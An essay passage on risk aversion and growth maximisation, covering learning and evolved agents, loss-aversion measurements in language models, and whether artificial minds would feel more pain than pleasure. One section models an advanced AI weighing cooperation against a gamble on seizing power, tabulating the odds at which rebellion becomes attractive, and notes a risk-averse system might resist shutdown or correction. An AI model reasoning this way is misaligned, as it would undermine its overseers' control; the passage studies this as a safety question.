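The program becomes cautious partly because its experience is limited. The average over all possible histories still favours the risky action up to 50%, however often the choice repeats. But as Verbruggen and colleagues note, the enormous windfalls are so rare that typical outcomes dominate what the program experiences. In the coin experiment, by contrast, the program encountered a few windfalls in its 100,000 episodes and learned to overvalue large stakes. How cautious a learner becomes may therefore depend on whether it encounters a windfall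 during training, as well as on its objective.

Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, instead score the program on a weighted mixture of the usual objective (expected reward) and an estimate of growth (a modified geometric mean). They tested this on two standard problems, landing a simulated spacecraft and balancing a pole. The median score improved at every weight they tried in the first problem and at most weights in the second.

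Kelly's kind of caution probably did not produce this improvement. The modified geometric mean adds up the rewards from $N$ consecutive steps, takes the $N$th root of the total's absolute value and restores the sign. For the spacecraft, $N$ was 2, so a total of +100 counts as +10 and a total of −100 as −10. Losses therefore weigh no more than equal gains. Taken alone, the formula even scores a gamble above a certain loss of the same average size, since an even chance of −200 or 0 counts as −7.1 and a certain −100 counts as −10. The scores may have improved only because shrinking very large rewards helps a program learn.

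Baumann and colleagues' 2026 review says that researchers have applied all these methods only to fairly simple problems. Nobody yet has a good measure, they add, of how far the usual test problems depart from the assumption that the average over time equals the average over many runs. So it is too early to say how often ordinary training makes real systems reckless.

#### Caution that evolves

*Risk Aversion in Non-Ergodic Systems* (Kendiukhov, 2024) replaced learning with simulated evolution. Each of 1,000 agents started with the belief that the same coin had a 50% chance of landing heads. In each round, the agents used their beliefs to calculate the expected result of a toss, and the simulation compared these predictions with the actual growth rate over 1,000 tosses. The ten agents with the closest predictions survived. The next generation inherited the average of their beliefs, with small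 random changes.

After many rounds, the agents became pessimistic and treated tails as about 1.59 times as likely as heads, although the coin was fair. This is close to the theoretical prediction. The coin's geometric mean is 0.949, and for an agent's expected value to equal that, it must believe that heads has a probability of $(0.949-0.6)/0.9 \approx 0.39$. When Kendiukhov added a chance that wealth would be multiplied by zero, the imbalance grew about tenfold.

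The simulation neatly shows that a bias can compensate for the wrong kind of average, but much of its conclusion is built into its design. The agents never staked anything. They survived by predicting the growth rate, so selection was bound to favour beliefs that reproduced it. Kendiukhov also acknowledges that the geometric mean would matter less if the agents had many gambles at once. Finally, the agents evolved a distorted belief about a coin, which is different from a strong dislike of losing.

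### Do language models fear losses?

Language models such as ChatGPT learn mainly by predicting human text, so they might pick up human attitudes to risk without having money to lose. Several research groups have given these models choices between gambles and fitted prospect theory to their answers. In the theory, λ is again the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain, and it averages about 2 in people.

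*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports estimates of λ from 0.88 to 1.59 across nine models. More detailed estimates were 1.07 to 1.28 for kimi-k2.5 and 1.005 to 1.04 for gpt-5-nano, which is statistically above 1 but far below the human average. The models mostly followed expected value and tended to prefer a sure option when the expected values were equal. They showed an asymmetry between gains and losses when they rated outcomes one at a time, but not in their choices.

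This is almost the reverse of what Kermer and colleagues found in people, who expected losses to hurt more than they actually did. The models' ratings show an asymmetry that their choices lack. A model's rating of a loss is therefore poor evidence of how it will act. It is even weaker evidence of a feeling, because people often write that losses are painful and a model can reproduce this.

Other measurements of loss aversion also vary. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models an even chance of a gain or a loss and looked for the point at which they accepted half of the gambles. The versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering had a λ of about 1. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) found that some models weighed losses more heavily than gains and others did the reverse. Risk aversion was more consistent. Where prospect theory fitted well, the exponent relating value to the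 size of a gain was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. With an exponent of 0.5, and if probabilities are taken at face value, an even chance of $100 is worth the same as a certain $25.

Estimates of loss aversion also depend on how researchers define it. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fits choices with two versions of prospect theory. One measures loss aversion with λ, and the other compares how sharply a model responds to differences between losses and to differences between gains. A model could look loss-averse by one measure and neutral by the other.

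#### Growth, text or prompt

Maximising long-run growth probably doesn't explain these attitudes. In such tests, a model usually has no balance, and its winnings don't carry over to the next question. It is like Kelly's gambler who may bet only one dollar a week, and who should choose by expected value. A λ of about 1 is consistent with that, but we would also expect it from a program that just calculates averages. The moderate risk aversion is harder to explain by growth, because it applies to hypothetical sums and not to shares of the model's wealth.

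A better test would tell the model its balance and whether winnings carry over to the next bet. If a model maximises growth, and it is offered repeated even-money bets with a 60% chance of winning, it should stake 20% of its balance when it can reinvest its winnings and the most it is allowed to bet when it can't. If it gave the same answer in both cases, something other than maximising growth would explain its caution.

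Training text is a more plausible source. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) gave five language models choices set in various scenarios and found that their willingness to take risks depended on the kind of gains and losses at stake. It also included a condition that presented the choice in purely mathematical terms. The paper proposes that human language contains people's judgements about risk, so a model that learns the language also acquires their bias. That would explain why the setting matters, but the further training models receive after learning to predict text could also make them cautious about some subjects.

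A model's attitude to losses may also come from the prompt. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) describes a direct test of this. ChatGPT and Qwen first read about an experiment in which the participants were either loss-averse or gain-seeking, and the sample was either small or large. The models then accept or refuse a series of gambles, each offering a gain of $6 against a varying loss. If a model accepts a loss of $4 but refuses one of $5, its λ is the average of 6/4 and 6/5, which is 1.35. If a model's λ follows whichever experiment it has just read about, λ is weak evidence of a stable preference. If the sample size also makes no difference, the model is probably copying the result without weighing it as evidence.

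### Points against stated pain

In 2024, Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and colleagues asked language models to score as many points as possible in a simple game. In some versions, the highest-scoring option came with a penalty described as pain of a given intensity. In others, a lower-scoring option came with a reward described as pleasure.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Command R+, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B each made at least one trade-off of the expected kind, mostly choosing points until the stated pain or pleasure passed some threshold, then mostly choosing to avoid the pain or gain the pleasure. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain however mild, but tended to choose points over pleasure however intense.

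In the last result, the pain existed only as a word in the instructions. The models had no lineage or balance to protect, yet they appeared to show a strong asymmetry between pain and pleasure. A model could avoid the described pain because stories in its training data describe people avoiding pain, or because its developers trained it to steer away from harm. The experiment shows that some models can weigh described pain according to its intensity. As a test of whether anything hurts them, it has the same weakness as the ratings, because a system that felt nothing could learn the same answers from human writing.

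### Training systems to be risk-averse

Some AI safety researchers want to deliberately train AI systems to be risk-averse. They worry about an advanced system that could either cooperate with people for a modest reward or gamble on seizing far more. A system that values resources in proportion to their amount might gamble even if success was unlikely, while a risk-averse one would prefer the sure reward.

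Suppose a system has 1 unit of resources and will have 2 if it cooperates. If it rebels, it will have 1,000 with probability $p$ and otherwise keep its 1 unit. The table gives the value of $p$ above which rebellion becomes attractive.

| How the system values $x$ units | Prize of 1,000 | Prize of a billion |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to $x$ | 0.1% | 0.0000001% |
| As the logarithm of $x$ | 10% | 3.3% |
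| As $1-e^{-x}$, which levels off | 63% | 63% |

Kelly's logarithm makes the system much more cautious, but a large enough prize could still lead it to rebel. A utility function that levels off gives stronger protection because it caps the value of any prize. If failure left the system with nothing, though, the logarithm would rule out rebellion unless success were certain.

Part of the technique already exists. Verbruggen and colleagues describe earlier work that trained programs on exponentially transformed rewards or penalised them for variable results. They say that penalising variance approximately maximises growth when wealth multiplies. But the experiments with coins and simulated spacecraft are very different from a system that could seize power, and the measurements of λ suggest that present language models do not have stable attitudes to build on.

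Risk aversion could also make a system more dangerous. A system with a logarithmic goal would assign infinite negative value to losing its last resources. If it predicted that people might take them away, it would have a strong reason to resist, perhaps by drastic means. Whether caution makes a system safer depends on what it counts as a loss, so designers would have to make sure that it does not count being switched off or corrected as a loss.

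### Would artificial minds suffer more than they enjoy?

Suppose a growth-maximising agent had feelings. If it stakes 20% of its capital on a bet with a 60% chance of winning, a win raises the logarithm of its capital by 0.182 and a loss lowers it by 0.223. If its feelings matched these rewards, losing would feel about 1.2 times as bad as winning felt good.

If its feelings matched prediction errors instead, as in Daswani and Leike's definition of happiness, the logarithm would not change how losses compare with wins. The agent expects its log capital to grow by 0.020 per bet, so a win is 0.162 better than expected and a loss is 0.243 worse, a ratio of 1.5. If it counted coins instead of taking the logarithm, the errors would be 16% and 24% of its capital, also a ratio of 1.5. In any bet with two outcomes, the ratio of the errors depends only on the outcomes' probabilities. Maximising growth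 therefore gives the agent at most a mild asymmetry, far smaller than the difference between the worst pains and the best pleasures.

Shulman expects pleasure and pain to take equal resources in artificial minds. *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* supports this with the example of hardware built to produce as much pleasure or as much pain as possible. Such hardware would not have to guide an animal away from predators, so the dangers that shaped animal feelings would be irrelevant to it. The pleasure and pain versions would also have similar requirements for reflection, decision-making and memory.

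In the comments, Gwern objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so we should expect more painful mental states than pleasant ones. Shulman answered that evolution links pain to states in which the body works badly, and said he saw no need to copy this link in artificial minds. Gwern then asked whether they were discussing isolated minds or minds connected to the world. A mind with goals in the world and accurate information about it can be satisfied only when the world is as it wants, which is hard to arrange.

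An isolated mind could feel bliss all the time, but a trading agent that felt bliss whatever happened to its account would have no reason to trade well. Shulman's argument is therefore strongest for minds with no work to do. For working agents, he would need to show that milder or differently distributed feelings can guide them equally well, and that their builders would choose such designs.

Magnus Vinding, in the Center for Reducing Suffering's reply, questions the assumption of symmetry and finds no real justification for it in Shulman's post. He also argues that the asymmetry could return, because intense suffering seems to have helped animals survive and reproduce and might also help artificial beings that compete with one another. He considers beings designed for maximal motivation and driven by maximal suffering. He offers this as some evidence about the future, not as a prediction.

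Another reader of Shulman's post concluded instead that competition would make both extreme pleasure and extreme pain rare. If artificial beings compete for resources, those that spend them on either extreme for its own sake should lose to those that spend them on reproducing. Suffering could still survive because it is useful, as in Vinding's scenario, but only if it helps those beings reproduce at least as much as the resources spent on it would have.

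Vinding would therefore need to show that the intensity of suffering gives an advantage beyond the caution it produces. Competition between agents that reinvest their money favours a stake of 20% over 10% or 40%, but a program can calculate that stake from a one-line formula, without any warning signal. Strong signals helped animals partly because a hungry or determined animal might otherwise ignore damage to its body. Builders of artificial agents may be able to prevent this kind of mistake more directly, by giving the agent a stake limit it cannot override. Vinding's case would be stronger if agents with such limits regularly lost to agents driven by extreme penalties, and if there were good reason to think that those penalties hurt.
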